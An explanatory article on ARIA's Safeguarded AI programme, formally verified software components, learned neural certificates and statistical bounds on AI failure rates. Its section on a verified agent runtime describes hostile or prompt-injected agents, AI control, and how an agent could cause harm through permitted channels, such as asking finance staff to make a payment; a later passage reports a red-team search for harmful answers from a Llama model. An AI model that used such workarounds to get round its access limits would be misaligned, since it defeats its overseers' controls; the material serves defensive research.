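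### Why ARIA changed course

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme, the largest attempt to build on these results, began with a more ambitious goal. In 2024 it set out to show that gatekeepers work in safety-critical fields, and so to help persuade the world to deploy powerful AI only through them.

The programme had three parts, covering tools, machine learning and applications. The machine-learning part was to train AI systems to use the tools. In June 2025, ARIA invited applications for a single £18 million grant for this work, open only to a British non-profit with world-class security and a board committed to the public interest. For-profit companies and universities couldn't host the work. Applicants also had to raise at least £3.6 million from other sources. They could write up to 10 pages about their technical plans and up to 40 about governance, funding, security and other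 organisational matters. The emphasis on governance and security suggests that ARIA thought the results might be dangerous.

Nobody got the grant. Shortly before applications closed, Dalrymple, who then ran the programme, told colleagues he would more likely than not select no team. The agency's chief technology officer asked why they didn't just stop. In an interview ARIA published on 28 November 2025, Dalrymple explained that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than he had expected. Measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, matched his impression. He now expected general-purpose models to gain many of the skills the grant was meant to develop, even without it.

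ARIA then cancelled its planned second call for cyber-physical applications, software that controls things like power grids. The call was meant to demonstrate a safer way of deploying AI than a chat interface that does anything for anyone. According to ARIA's programme page, the plan assumed that the most dangerous AI might not become openly available, and progress had shown this to be false. Projects from the first round could finish, including one led by the start-up HASH that had interviewed more than 80 people who work in pharmaceutical supply chains. Dalrymple became technical adviser, and Nora Ammann, who had helped run the programme from the beginning, took over as director.

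Ammann wrote in a May 2026 thesis that the programme changed direction because frontier AI had advanced faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

Both reasons fit the case of a late prover much better than a stalled one. Proving was getting better, and ARIA was counting on that. But the same models could also attack software, and people could already use them without a gatekeeper.

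The political reason may matter even more for the choice of fallback. Unlike a gatekeeper, a verified firewall protects its owner whatever anyone else does, so a water company can buy one without waiting for a treaty. ARIA says it believes in the programme's vision as much as before, and the thesis still includes power grids and medical devices among later applications. But half of the original purpose was to persuade the world to adopt gatekeepers, and the new plan doesn't depend on that.

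### What the £18 million buys instead

ARIA moved the money to its tools, an open-source kit for writing models, specifications and proofs. Existing proof software was built by and for people, whereas Ammann wants a system in which many AI agents work in parallel on their own copies of a large body of proofs and merge the results. It would store a theorem only with a valid proof, and would check each addition without rechecking the rest. The theory behind it should cover systems that combine software with physics and chance, and allow for certificates learned by neural networks, which the next section discusses. She compares it to the relational model of 1970, on which SQL databases are based.

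Dalrymple argued that general AI progress would make a machine-learning team unnecessary, but not ARIA's tools, because AI companies need hard new tasks to train their models on. Proof checkers are good for this training. They are harder to cheat than a set of tests because a proof has to cover every case. If the companies train on ARIA's tools, their next models will be better at using them.

That is plausible, but ARIA's tools have competition from Lean and Rocq, which long predate AI agents and were used for the big results of 2026. Under the June 2025 timetable, ARIA's tools would be finished only in August or September 2027, a few months before the programme ends, though the extra money is supposed to speed this up. The case for them is stronger where Lean and Rocq offer less ready-made help, as with a power grid with uncertain demand, than for ordinary software.

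### A £20 million test of component proofs

ARIA opened a £20 million call on 20 May 2026 to fund the applications. Its premise is that attackers' advantage over defenders comes from how people build software and isn't inevitable. An attack over a network drives a program into a state its designers didn't intend. If engineers specify every acceptable behaviour and prove that the program always stays within that specification, the attacker has no unintended state to exploit.

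ARIA limits this claim to what it calls pure cyber, meaning attacks that consist of sending bits through wires. This excludes phishing, misconfigured systems, supply-chain tampering and physical side channels, which leak secrets through things like power use. Pure cyber accounts for an estimated 30–40% of the damage from cyberattacks, so even complete success would leave most of the damage untouched. ARIA still values a robust solution at a trillion pounds a year or more worldwide. It bases this on a 2020 estimate of total damage, extended to 2025 by what it calls a naive projection, so the figure is only a rough guide.

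The verified firewall was Dalrymple's favourite for a first demonstration. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control used to have dedicated wires between their sites, and many of these connections now run over the internet. He wanted to make such point-to-point links provably secure. The closest thing among the call's example targets is control software for WireGuard, a widely used system for private networks over the internet. Its specification is a grown-up version of the packet filter's, and it includes the same danger of a device that stays connected after losing its permission. ARIA gives six examples in all:

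| Component | What the proof would establish | What it would take for granted |
|---|---|---|
| Control software for a WireGuard network | Devices learn about and reach only the machines that the access policy allows, even after keys or permissions change | The encrypted tunnel and the issuing of identities |
| SSH server, for remote login | The server follows the standard or rejects the input, and opens a session only after valid authentication | Cryptographic routines and the operating-system kernel |
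| TLS 1.3 server, for encrypted web traffic | The same for TLS, and no attacker can force weaker encryption | Cryptographic routines, certificate checks, the operating system and the hardware |
| Output path of an AI service | Every output goes through every required check, in order | That the checks catch what they should |
| Kernel of a proof checker | The kernel accepts only what follows from the axioms | The axioms and a small trusted base |
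| Runtime for AI agents | An agent can use only the tools, files and connections for which it holds a token | That whoever hands out the tokens chooses well |

Proving these targets is much harder than proving that a library never crashes. The SSH proof, for example, has to hold for any order in which network input and internal signals arrive. Anthropic and Theorem left this kind of concurrency out of their proofs, and a timing problem of this kind caused a 2024 bug called regreSSHion. The proof-checker target, however, may already be largely out of date, because con-leche gives Lean much of what that target includes.

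ARIA planned to fund three to six building teams at about £2.5–3.5 million each, and a separate attacking team at £2–3 million. In each eight-week cycle, the builders spend six weeks making and proving a component, the attackers spend one week trying to break it, and everyone spends the last week studying the result and picking the next target. The attackers can watch the whole building phase, and the builders must publish their specifications and proofs.

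The budget shows how much ARIA expects from AI. ARIA plans for teams of two to four people and up to £200,000 of computing per cycle, which could total £1.6 million over eight cycles, about half of a typical grant. Three people working for the full 15 months would put in less than four person-years, while seL4 took 27. To produce anything on that scale, a team would need AI to do most of the work.

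The attackers have only a week, and one team may have up to five systems to attack at once. Looking for coding errors that the proof already rules out would waste that time. Their best chance is to find something the specification omits, and because they have seen the proof, they know its assumptions.

The first teams were due to start on 1 September 2026. In early December, ARIA was still promising on its programme page to announce the successful applicants "in the coming months", so outsiders can't yet tell what anyone is building or how well it withstands attack. Building teams can still apply. Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA*, a notice for applicants, gave 31 October as the next cut-off, and ARIA now reviews proposals every quarter. Companies outside the programme are working on similar targets. Galois' *AI + formal methods* lists using AI to verify old VPN software among the firm's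 examples, but gives no results.

### Messages, chips and DNA

Besides network software, another candidate is Signal, the encrypted messaging app, which one project aims to verify. Signal is attractive because the property to prove is easy to state. Only the people in a conversation should be able to read it. A proof could cover the encryption protocol and the code that implements it, so that an AI that intercepts every message on the network still learns nothing about their content. The proof wouldn't cover the phone, where spyware can read the screen after Signal decrypts a message, or mistakes by users. In March 2025, senior American officials accidentally added a journalist to a Signal group about air strikes in Yemen, and he could read the messages even though the encryption worked correctly.

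Hardware is harder to prove secure than software because an attacker can have physical access to it. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that detect tampering and respond by erasing their secret keys. A chip without its keys can no longer sign messages, so anyone who relies on it will notice. This could help enforce limits on AI, for instance if a chip runs large computations only with a signed permit. Engineers can prove that once a sensor fires, the chip's digital logic erases the keys before anything else can read them. But whether the sensor fires when someone freezes the chip or grinds it open from the back depends on the physics of the device. Omohundro accepts that addressing physical attacks requires modeling the device and proving security against a class of attackers, which goes beyond common practice today.

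A well-chosen specification can make a problem much simpler, as the example of a DNA synthesiser shows. Critics objected that nobody can prove which DNA sequences are harmless, because that depends on the whole human body. Ammann replied that a proof could be cautious and show only that none of a virus's proteins can get it into a human cell, although this standard would also forbid some useful gene therapies. She conceded that such a proof is beyond current abilities.

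Omohundro proposes a much simpler approach, in which a biosafety board draws up a list of approved sequences and the machine makes only those. The board judges the biology, so the proof only has to cover the program that compares a requested sequence with the list. Engineers could produce that proof today, at least for the software.

The machine would be less useful, because many researchers buy a synthesiser to make sequences that nobody has made before, and each of these would have to wait for the board. The specification also has a gap. Laboratories routinely join short pieces of DNA into longer ones, so five approved pieces of 200 bases could become one dangerous gene of 1,000, even though the machine followed its specification every time. To close this gap, the board would have to consider what people can build from all the approved pieces together, which would reintroduce much of the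 difficult biology.

### When proved parts don't add up

Software has the same problem. Suppose the water company's filter is proven never to pass on more than 100 commands a second, and the pump controller is proven to handle every command correctly as long as no more than 50 arrive each second. Both proofs are valid, but the filter could still pass on 80 commands a second, and neither proof guarantees what the pumps will do at that rate.

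The remedy is to state what each part assumes and guarantees, then prove that each assumption follows from the other parts' guarantees. This needs care when two parts depend on each other. Suppose the filter stays within its limit in each second if the controller confirmed all the commands from the previous second, and the controller confirms all the commands in a second if the filter stays within its limit during that second. If both behave correctly in the first second, they will do so in every later second. But if each part needs the other to behave correctly in the same second, the argument is circular and proves nothing, because both could fail together while each still satisfied its conditional guarantee.

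Real components are rarely designed to fit together. The proof of ARIA's SSH server would assume that the operating-system kernel is correct. seL4 is a verified kernel, but an ordinary SSH server expects files, user accounts and signals, which seL4 does not provide. Someone would have to write and verify a layer in between. The proofs are also in different languages, with seL4's in Isabelle, CompCert's in Rocq and con-leche's in Lean, so no single checker can confirm the combination.

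Better provers would help a lot by translating proofs between languages, as Theorem Labs has done from Rocq to Lean, and by working through hundreds of small proof obligations where components meet. People still have to notice that an obligation exists, because a prover can compare two values only if someone has recorded both.

Some assumptions will always remain unproven, and their risks add up. If a system rests on 20 assumptions and each has a 1% chance of failing in a given year, the chance that at least one fails can be as high as 20%. One such assumption is that the proof applies to the version of the system that is running. Ammann points out that a regulator who receives a proof from a company needs good reason to believe this.

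Side channels are a different kind of gap, because a correct component can still leak secrets through them. Suppose a program compares a typed password with the stored one letter by letter and stops at the first difference. It meets the specification "accept if and only if the two are equal", but it takes slightly longer when the first letter is right, so an attacker who can measure the time precisely can find the letters one by one. For eight lower-case letters this takes at most 208 attempts, instead of up to 209 billion.

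Engineers can put timing into the specification by requiring the program to perform the same steps whatever the secret is, and provers can handle that requirement. But the processor may still take more or less time depending on what is in its cache, and its official description usually includes no guarantees about this. ARIA would like proofs to extend from source code to compiled programs and eventually to the circuits, since attackers can work at any layer the proof leaves out. It admits that the groundwork is often missing. Many instruction sets are described only in hundreds of pages of prose, with ambiguities that come to light when two chips behave differently.

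### Whether this counts as AI safety

Some critics of guaranteed-safe AI think better software security would be very valuable but isn't really an AI safety agenda, since people wanted secure software long before they worried about AI. The criticism has some merit. ARIA's website used to list the programme under an area called "Mathematics for Safe AI", which by December 2026 had been renamed "Trust Everything, Everywhere".

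One reply is that a safe AI is of little use if somebody steals it. Even if a company carefully controls how people use a powerful model, a foreign intelligence service that copies the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, can remove the safeguards and use it for anything. ARIA's call therefore includes the software that runs AI models, with proofs that weights and users' data stay confidential. The argument is sound but incomplete, because spies can also bribe an employee, a threat that pure cyber does not cover.

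Ammann's own reply is that making water, power and hospitals hard to break into limits the damage that a hostile AI, or a person with an AI, can do to everyone else. Society then has more time to deal with other problems. This doesn't require anyone to control the AI or even to know where it is, which is an advantage now that strong models are widely available. However, this general protection works against an AI only to the extent that the AI attacks through the components that engineers have proved.

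The runtime for AI agents answers the objection best. Its designers assume the agent is hostile, or that somebody has taken it over with a malicious instruction hidden in a web page. Each agent runs in its own compartment and starts with no rights. It gets a token for each tool or file it may use, and it can't forge tokens or give a helper more rights than it has. An agent that holds only a token to read one folder can't send that folder anywhere, however clever it is. This would directly help AI control, the branch of safety research that tries to get useful work out of models that may be working against their users.

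The proof only covers what the agent can reach, though, and the agent can still cause harm through permitted channels. For example, an agent that may send emails but not make payments can ask someone in the finance department to make one. Tighter tokens would prevent this, but an agent that can't write to anyone would be much less useful as an assistant. The verified output path has the same limit, because its proof doesn't cover what the filter misses.

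## Learned certificates for small neural networks

A proof about a firewall can follow the programmer's reasoning, but no such reasoning exists for a neural network that balances a power grid. Engineers can instead train a second function, called a learned certificate, and check that it has properties that imply the controlled system is safe.

Learned certificates make a general automated prover unnecessary for some systems. Training finds the certificate, and existing solvers check it. Ammann considers such certificates a promising alternative for systems like the power grid. This fallback still works if provers stall permanently, at least for networks small enough to check.

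### Lyapunov and barrier functions

The classic certificate is the Lyapunov function, which control engineers use to prove that a system settles down. *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (Abate, 2025) compares it to stored energy. A pendulum with friction keeps losing energy, so we know without calculating its swings that it must end up hanging still.

Suppose a list of numbers x describes the system's state, for instance an angle and a speed. The state changes at a rate f(x) and should settle at x = 0. A function V proves that it does, for starting points near enough to 0, if it meets three conditions:

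- V(0) = 0.
- V(x) > 0 everywhere else.
- ∇V(x) · f(x) < 0 everywhere else, where ∇V lists the slopes of V. This means that V falls as the system moves.

If f(x) = −x, then V(x) = x² works, because 2x · (−x) = −2x² is negative.

A barrier function proves that a system never enters an unsafe state. It is a function B with B(x) ≤ 0 at every starting state and B(x) > 0 at every unsafe state, such that no step leads from a state where B ≤ 0 to one where B > 0. For the water tank whose valve stays shut above 95 centimetres, B = level − 98 is a barrier function if the level starts at 98 or below, because the level then never passes 98. The condition B ≤ 0 is an invariant, and writing it as a function lets a computer search for it by training.

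Both kinds of certificate replace a question about all future behavior with a question about what happens next from each state, which a solver may be able to answer.

### Training, checking and retraining

Training alone guarantees nothing, since a network can meet the conditions at a million sampled states and fail between them. Researchers therefore alternate between training and checking, in a loop that *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) describes as counterexample-guided inductive synthesis:

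1. A learner samples states and trains a network to meet the conditions there, with a penalty for each violation.
2. A solver searches the whole range of states for a violation.
3. If the solver finds one, the learner adds that state to its training data and trains again.
4. If the solver proves that there is none, the network is a valid certificate.

*Hyperlyve* (Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates the loop on a system with two variables, where x₁ changes at the rate −x₁ + x₁x₂ and x₂ at the rate −x₂. Every path converges to zero, yet no polynomial is a Lyapunov function for the whole plane. The first candidate for V, a network with eight neurons, divides a square around zero into 16 regions and is linear in each. A linear function takes its lowest value at a corner of the region, so the tool can confirm that V is positive by testing only the corners. The slopes of V are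 also constant within each region, so f is the only complicated part left in the third condition.

The candidate failed in ten of the 16 regions, and each failure gave the learner a new state to train on. With 16 neurons, the loop reached a valid certificate in about 8 seconds.

Even a valid certificate may cover fewer starting points than it seems to. V has been checked only on the square where x₁ and x₂ each run from −10 to 10. A path that starts at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 10 leaves the square almost at once, and x₁ climbs to about 800 before it comes back. The guarantee therefore covers only starting points from which the system could not leave the square without V rising.

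### When chance is involved

Many systems are partly random, so a proof can at most limit their probability of failure. The certificate is a function V that is never negative, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and has an average value after the next step that is at most its current value (the supermartingale property). The probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is then at most the value of V at the start.

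To see why, suppose each run stops the moment it becomes unsafe. The average of V still can't grow, so it stays at most V(start). If a fraction p of runs become unsafe, V is at least 1 where those runs stop and at least 0 in the rest, so its average is at least p. Hence p ≤ V(start).

Suppose that each minute a tank's level rises by 1 centimetre with probability 1/3 and falls by 1 centimetre with probability 2/3. The tank starts at 90, overflows at 100, and shuts down for good if it runs dry. One valid certificate is V = level/100, since the level falls by a third of a centimetre on average. It shows that the risk of overflow is at most 90%, which is too loose to be useful. A better certificate is V = 2^(level − 100). A rise doubles V and a fall halves it, so its expected next value is ⅓ · 2V + ⅔ · ½V = V. This lowers the bound to 2⁻¹⁰, or about 0.1%, which is almost exactly the true risk.

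Neural networks are used instead of simple formulas because a network can follow the true probability more closely than a linear function can, and extra neurons bring it closer still (*Quantitative Verification with Neural Networks*, 2023).

If the operators let the tank refill after it runs dry, a solver would report level 0 as a counterexample, because from there V can double or stay the same but can't fall. Retraining won't help, because the claim is now false, since a tank that runs forever will eventually overflow. The operators can still calculate a limit on the risk over a single year. If V grows in expectation by at most c per step, the risk over n steps is at most V(start) + cn. Here c is a third of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, so the 525,600 minutes of a year add less than 10⁻²⁴ to the limit. In a less obvious case, the operators wouldn't know whether the loop was failing because the system was unsafe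 or because the learner had picked a poor network.

Researchers have extended the method to more complex goals. *Neural Continuous-Time Supermartingale Certificates* (2024) studies an inverted pendulum controlled by a neural network and disturbed by random forces. It gives an upper limit on the chance that the pendulum fails to reach a target region and stay there while avoiding forbidden regions. In *Compositional policy learning in stochastic control systems with formal guarantees* (2023), Žikelić and colleagues split a longer task into stages and train a controller and a certificate for each. They tested this in a simulated nine-room environment. Splitting the task keeps each certificate small, but the risks accumulate. If each of nine stages is guaranteed to succeed with probability 99%, the guarantee for the whole task is only about 91%.

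### Results on chips, robots and epidemics

The method's clearest win over established tools has been on computer chips. In *Neural Model Checking*, Giacobbe, Kroening and colleagues (2024) wanted to prove that circuits never stop doing what they should, such as a buffer that keeps filling up and emptying. Their certificate is a neural network that reads the circuit's registers and outputs a number that drops at every clock tick while the buffer isn't full. For a buffer with room for seven packets, the number runs from 14 down to 1. It can't drop forever, so the buffer must fill up again.

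They tested the method on 194 tasks from ten standard designs, with a five-hour limit for each task. Networks with hidden layers of only 8 and 5 neurons solved 180 tasks, compared with 156 for the best commercial tool and 117 for the best academic one. Only four tasks needed retraining after a counterexample. However, the method failed all ten tasks for a display controller because training got stuck, while the commercial tool solved all ten. Chips are also an unusually favourable case for this method, since the design file is an exact model of the circuit's logic.

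Systems with continuous states are harder. Abate's group in Oxford built Fossil, one of the best-known tools for them, and Yarbrough and colleagues tested it on models of an epidemic in which each number is the infected share of one place. With ten neurons, Fossil needed under 3 seconds for three places and more than ten minutes for seven, and at eight it ran out of its one-hour limit. These are a competitor's measurements, but the steep rise is typical of the field. Yarbrough and colleagues' own tool got further:

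| System | Numbers in the state | Neurons in the certificate | Linear regions | Time to train and check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum with a neural controller | 2 | 16 | 37 | 11 seconds |
| Lorenz system, a simple model of convection | 3 | 48 | 10,868 | 43 seconds |
| Robot arm with two joints and a neural controller | 4 | 42 | 3,010 | 53 minutes |
| Epidemic in ten places | 10 | 24 | 107 | 77 seconds |

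The robot arm took about 40 times as long as the epidemic model, although it has fewer than half as many state variables, so complicated dynamics can matter more than dimension. The proof for the arm also covers only joint angles within 22.5 degrees of the resting position. These results apply to real kinds of machine, but a useful robot has many more joints and moves them much further.

### The largest networks that tools can check

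In an annual competition for neural-network verifiers, the networks in the main benchmark for safety certificates have only 1,000 to 4,000 parameters, and their systems have two to six state variables. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters among the test problems, but that network is not part of the certificate benchmark.

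The two kinds of problem require very different proofs. For the image classifier, a tool has to show that slight changes to one picture don't change the label. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) point out in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that a safety certificate has to be valid in every state the system could be in. The list of test problems may also include some that no tool can solve, since a tool that runs out of time just scores no points. The 2025 winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 cases in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and the rest with a counterexample.

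The competition includes two image classifiers that use the transformer, the architecture behind language models. To make verification feasible, the designers limited them to two or three layers and replaced one of the standard components. They have at most 76,000 parameters and label only about 60% of images correctly. GPT-3, a language model from 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many.

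In one language benchmark, a chatbot should recognise when a user asks whether it is human, however the user phrases the question. A language model, which handles the meaning of the sentence and is not itself verified, turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers. A small network with 128 hidden neurons then classifies the list. The designers generate rephrasings of a question, draw the smallest box that contains all their lists, and ask for a proof that the small network classifies everything in the box correctly. The proof doesn't cover new rephrasings that the language model places outside the box.

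### What holds the method back

Dimension is the limit researchers mention most. Yarbrough and colleagues cite an estimate that a random network with m neurons has on the order of mᵖ/p! linear regions when the state consists of p numbers. For 48 neurons, this is about 18,000 regions with three numbers and 18 billion with ten. Trained networks can have far fewer, as in the epidemic example, but this isn't guaranteed. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026), which verified certificates for six systems using graphics processors, still calls very high dimensions a fundamental challenge. For random systems, *Verifying Probabilistic Regions of Attraction with Neural Lyapunov Functions for Stochastic Systems* (2025) reports that generating the training data also becomes computationally demanding.

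Better provers would remove only part of this difficulty. Yarbrough and colleagues proved that checking a Lyapunov network of their kind is co-NP-complete. A single bad state refutes a certificate, but confirming that none exists can take exponentially long. Unless the complexity classes NP and co-NP are equal, which most experts doubt, some valid certificates have no short proof, so no prover could confirm them quickly. However, this result concerns the worst case, and engineers can choose networks that are easy to check.

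A harder problem is that the solver needs an explicit model of the dynamics, f, and for most of the world nobody can write one down. One competition benchmark for a small drone uses a common workaround, replacing the equations of flight with a neural network trained to imitate the drone's motion. Any proof then applies to the network rather than to the drone itself. Engineers can allow for differences between the two by requiring V to decrease under every disturbance up to a given size, as the 2026 work on robust control functions does, but they still need measurements of a real drone to set that size.

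The checkers deserve less trust than Lean's kernel. Ammann wants a small, trusted checker, but today's verifiers are large programs that use fast arithmetic with rounding errors. In the 2025 competition, the runner-up, NeuralSAT, gave five answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample. The organisers also found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another because the machines rounded differently. Giacobbe and colleagues avoid this problem by converting their networks to whole numbers before the check.

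The organisers' long-term goal is for verifiers to output proofs that a separate program can confirm. Such checks would matter even more now that AI writes some of the verifiers. Vibecheck, which came second among 13 tools in 2026, was built in two months with Claude Code. If provers arrive late, they could also turn existing certificates into formal proofs, and the controllers would not need retraining.

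### Using a large AI to design small ones

Since nobody can check a frontier model this way, proponents of guaranteed-safe AI would have it design small networks that people can check. Dalrymple's plan for the power grid already takes this approach. The large model proposes a controller and a certificate, and may also write the description of the grid and split the problem into manageable parts. The solver examines only what the large model produces, so the large model's size and goals don't matter as long as humans have reviewed the description of the grid and the specification.

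Learned certificates are most promising for jobs that a small network can do well. A pump, a battery or a chemical reactor has only a few important measurements, and engineers have controlled them for decades with formulas much simpler than a neural network. A large AI could produce thousands of small neural controllers, each with its own certificate, and discard any that failed the check.

Vision tasks are harder to verify because each camera image contains thousands of numbers. One benchmark in the competition uses a network that steers a taxiing aircraft by camera. The benchmark places an image generator in front of the controller, and the generator draws the view from four numbers, two for the aircraft's position and heading and two for changes in the surroundings. A verifier can handle four inputs, but the proof covers only views the generator can draw, so it may not hold if a real camera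 has mud on its lens.

Small networks can't replace a large model where people want a system that can do many kinds of task. No one knows how to build a general research assistant out of controllers with 4,000 parameters, or what its unsafe states would be. Companies will therefore keep deploying large models directly, and the model that designs the grid controller may also write code and send emails. A certificate for the controller doesn't make those other activities safe.

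## Statistical bounds from testing

Companies that deploy large models without a proof can use test results to put a statistical bound on how often those models fail. Testing requires a set of realistic tasks and a way to tell failures from successes, but no prover, world model or access to the system's internals, so evaluators can do it today for a language model or a self-driving car.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank ordinary testing near the bottom of their scale of verifiers. Its usefulness as a fallback depends on how low a failure rate it can establish and whether the trials resemble real use.

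### What a clean test record shows

If a system fails each trial independently with probability p, it passes n trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Evaluators usually consider a clean record implausible when this probability is below 5%, so the largest plausible p satisfies (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n · ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so p ≈ 3/n.

A million trials without a failure support a failure rate of at most 3 in a million at 95% confidence, meaning that a system with a higher failure rate would pass the test less than 5% of the time. The probability that this particular system is safe also depends on how many of the systems that come up for testing are bad, so it isn't necessarily 95%.

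The limit rises to about 4.7/n if the system fails once in the n trials, and to about 6.3/n if it fails twice. The Clopper–Pearson bound, from 1934, gives the limit for any number of failures and also works for small samples. In *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), a small language model made no errors of one kind in 41 cases and none of another kind in 22, which gave upper limits of 7% and 13% on its error rates.

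Very low failure rates take far longer to establish. Civil aviation commonly requires less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this by testing alone takes roughly 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single system.

Dalrymple and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to step in. They conclude that it probably fails less than once in a million miles. That conclusion is fair but weak, because a car that averages one failure per million miles would pass this test 37% of the time, which leaves only 63% confidence. At 95% confidence, a million miles without a failure shows only that the rate is below three per million miles. Showing that it is below one per million would take three million miles without a failure.

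Deaths are much rarer than interventions. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal events per 100 million miles in 2013, so a self-driving car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal event to show that it is no worse.

### Why testing can't reach aviation standards

*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, an early 1990s paper by Butler and Finelli at NASA, describes a flight system whose probability of failure during a ten-hour flight must not exceed one in a billion. At that limit, testers running one copy would wait an average of 1.1 million years for the first failure, and testers running 10,000 copies would still wait 114 years.

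Repairing each bug that testing finds can make a program more reliable, but reaching the required reliability this way can take impractically long. In one experiment, a program's failure probability per input fell from 98% after the first repair to 0.08% after the sixth. Butler and Finelli extrapolated such trends to the required reliability for six programs. They estimated that finding the last bug that needed repair would take between 45,000 and 680,000 years, depending on the program.

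According to *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993), if an observer with no prior knowledge sees a system run for a time t₀ without failure, the chance that it runs for a further time t without failure is t₀/(t₀ + t). After 1,000 hours without failure, the chance of another 1,000 is only 50%.

Strong prior beliefs don't solve the problem. Suppose someone wants to conclude, after 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, that a system has an even chance of running a million hours without one. Littlewood and Strigini showed that this person must have thought the chance was close to even before the test began. Nearly all the confidence comes from the prior belief.

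These results are less discouraging for some AI systems than for aircraft. Butler and Finelli noted an exception for systems that act rarely but are quick to test. If a system acts once a month and each test takes a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough. Evaluators can also test a language model's short answers quickly, by running thousands of copies in parallel. If each trial costs a tenth of a cent, 3 billion trials cost $3 million, which a large AI company could afford. An agent that works on each task for several days is much harder to test this way.

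Someone also has to judge the 3 billion answers. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), Littlewood and Strigini looked back at their earlier paper and wrote that cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible, so it mattered more whether people could trust the test equipment and the method of recognising failures. They also rejected the fixed numerical limits that others had attributed to them, because what testing can show varies from system to system.

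### What prior evidence can add

Evaluators often know something about a system before they test it. Bayesian reliability assessment expresses this knowledge as probabilities and updates them with the test results. It normally requires a complete probability distribution over possible failure rates, and when the data contain few failures, arbitrary details of that distribution can determine the conclusion. Conservative Bayesian inference avoids this by having evaluators state only the beliefs they can defend, then using the least favourable distribution that fits those beliefs.

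Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied this to self-driving cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose engineers are 90% sure before any road test that their car is 100 times safer than a human driver. In the least favourable case, the other 10% is the probability that the car is just slightly worse than a human driver, because testing takes longest to expose such a car. The odds that the car is safer start at 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires 19 to 1, so the test only has to roughly double them. That takes 69 million miles without a death, because the slightly worse car would drive that far without one only 47% of the time.

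That is a quarter of the 275 million miles that testing alone requires. But engineers who start with only 10% confidence need 476 million.

The 90% needs a justification, which Zhao and colleagues suggest could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. Proofs of critical components could therefore greatly reduce the testing a whole system needs. Nobody has comparable grounds for confidence in a large language model on its own.

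Updates weaken the evidence too. Suppose the company releases a new version after the car has driven its 69 million clean miles. If the engineers are 99% sure that the new version is no worse, they need another 19 million miles. If they are only 80% sure, they need 170 million, more than the original version needed. AI companies replace their models often, and a new model can behave quite differently from the last.

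Poor records can also make a system look safer than it is. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, considered a monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. In their example, the monitor makes 50,000 decisions, including two needless interventions and two missed dangers. If the log records only "four failures", evaluators can't tell how many were dangerous. They showed that even cautious attempts to allow for the missing detail can produce dangerously optimistic conclusions.

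### Certifying a language model

Because human labels are expensive, evaluators often use a second language model to judge the first one's answers. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to correct for the judge's mistakes. In the paper's simulations, people label 100 answers and the AI judge labels 10,000. The judge also labels the 100 human-checked answers, which shows how often it catches a real failure and how often it raises a false alarm.

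Suppose evaluators want to certify that a model fails less than 25% of the time, the threshold in one of these simulations. If the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 10% of good answers, it will flag 30% of the answers from a model exactly at the threshold. To pass, a model must therefore score below 30%, with some margin for chance. If people labeled 100 answers and found 25 failures, the limit under Feng and colleagues' formula is about 25% flagged, which corresponds to a true failure rate of 19%. Almost all of this margin comes from the small number of human labels, so having the AI judge more answers would hardly help.

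Feng and colleagues also tested the method on real models, using data on toxic comments, hate speech and unsafe answers. The method kept the rate of wrongly certified models at around the intended 5%. With a good judge, it certified acceptable models more often than a test based on the human labels alone.

A limit of 25% is too high to be useful for a dangerous system, and the method works poorly when failures are rare. Suppose the limit is one failure in 10,000 and the judge wrongly flags 1% of good answers. In a million answers, it would flag about 10,000 from a perfect model and 10,089 from a model at the limit. Evaluators would need over three million human labels to measure the judge's false-alarm rate precisely enough to tell the two models apart. People could establish the same limit without the judge by checking 30,000 answers and finding no failures. They could also recheck only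 the flagged answers, but then they wouldn't see the failures the judge missed.

Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) showed in *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* how little a sample without failures can reveal about rare ones. They asked a small Llama model for a list of bomb ingredients and counted an answer as harmful if it contained any of three chemical names. Random sampling with a budget of 1,000 tokens (word fragments) found no harmful answers. In one setting, the resulting upper limit on the failure rate was 4.9%.

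They then spent the same budget on a targeted search. It used the model's internal activations to follow possible answers that seemed to be heading towards harm, and added up the probabilities of the harmful ones it found. This showed that the true failure rate was at least 6 in ten million, which random sampling could easily miss even with a million answers. Such a search can prove that a model sometimes fails, but not that failures are rare. The result also covers only one prompt, and users can write any number of others.

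### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees how often a system's output includes the right answer, even if the underlying model is poor. Suppose evaluators have 99 questions with known answers. They use the model to score how implausible each correct answer is, then take the 90th-lowest score as a threshold. For a new question, the system returns every candidate answer that scores no higher than the threshold.

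If the new question comes from the same source as the others, the score of its correct answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking. It has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 90, so the list contains the correct answer at least 90% of the time. The guarantee holds even for a bad model because its lists are longer, but long lists may be useless. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) also uses such a threshold to decide whether a language model should answer.

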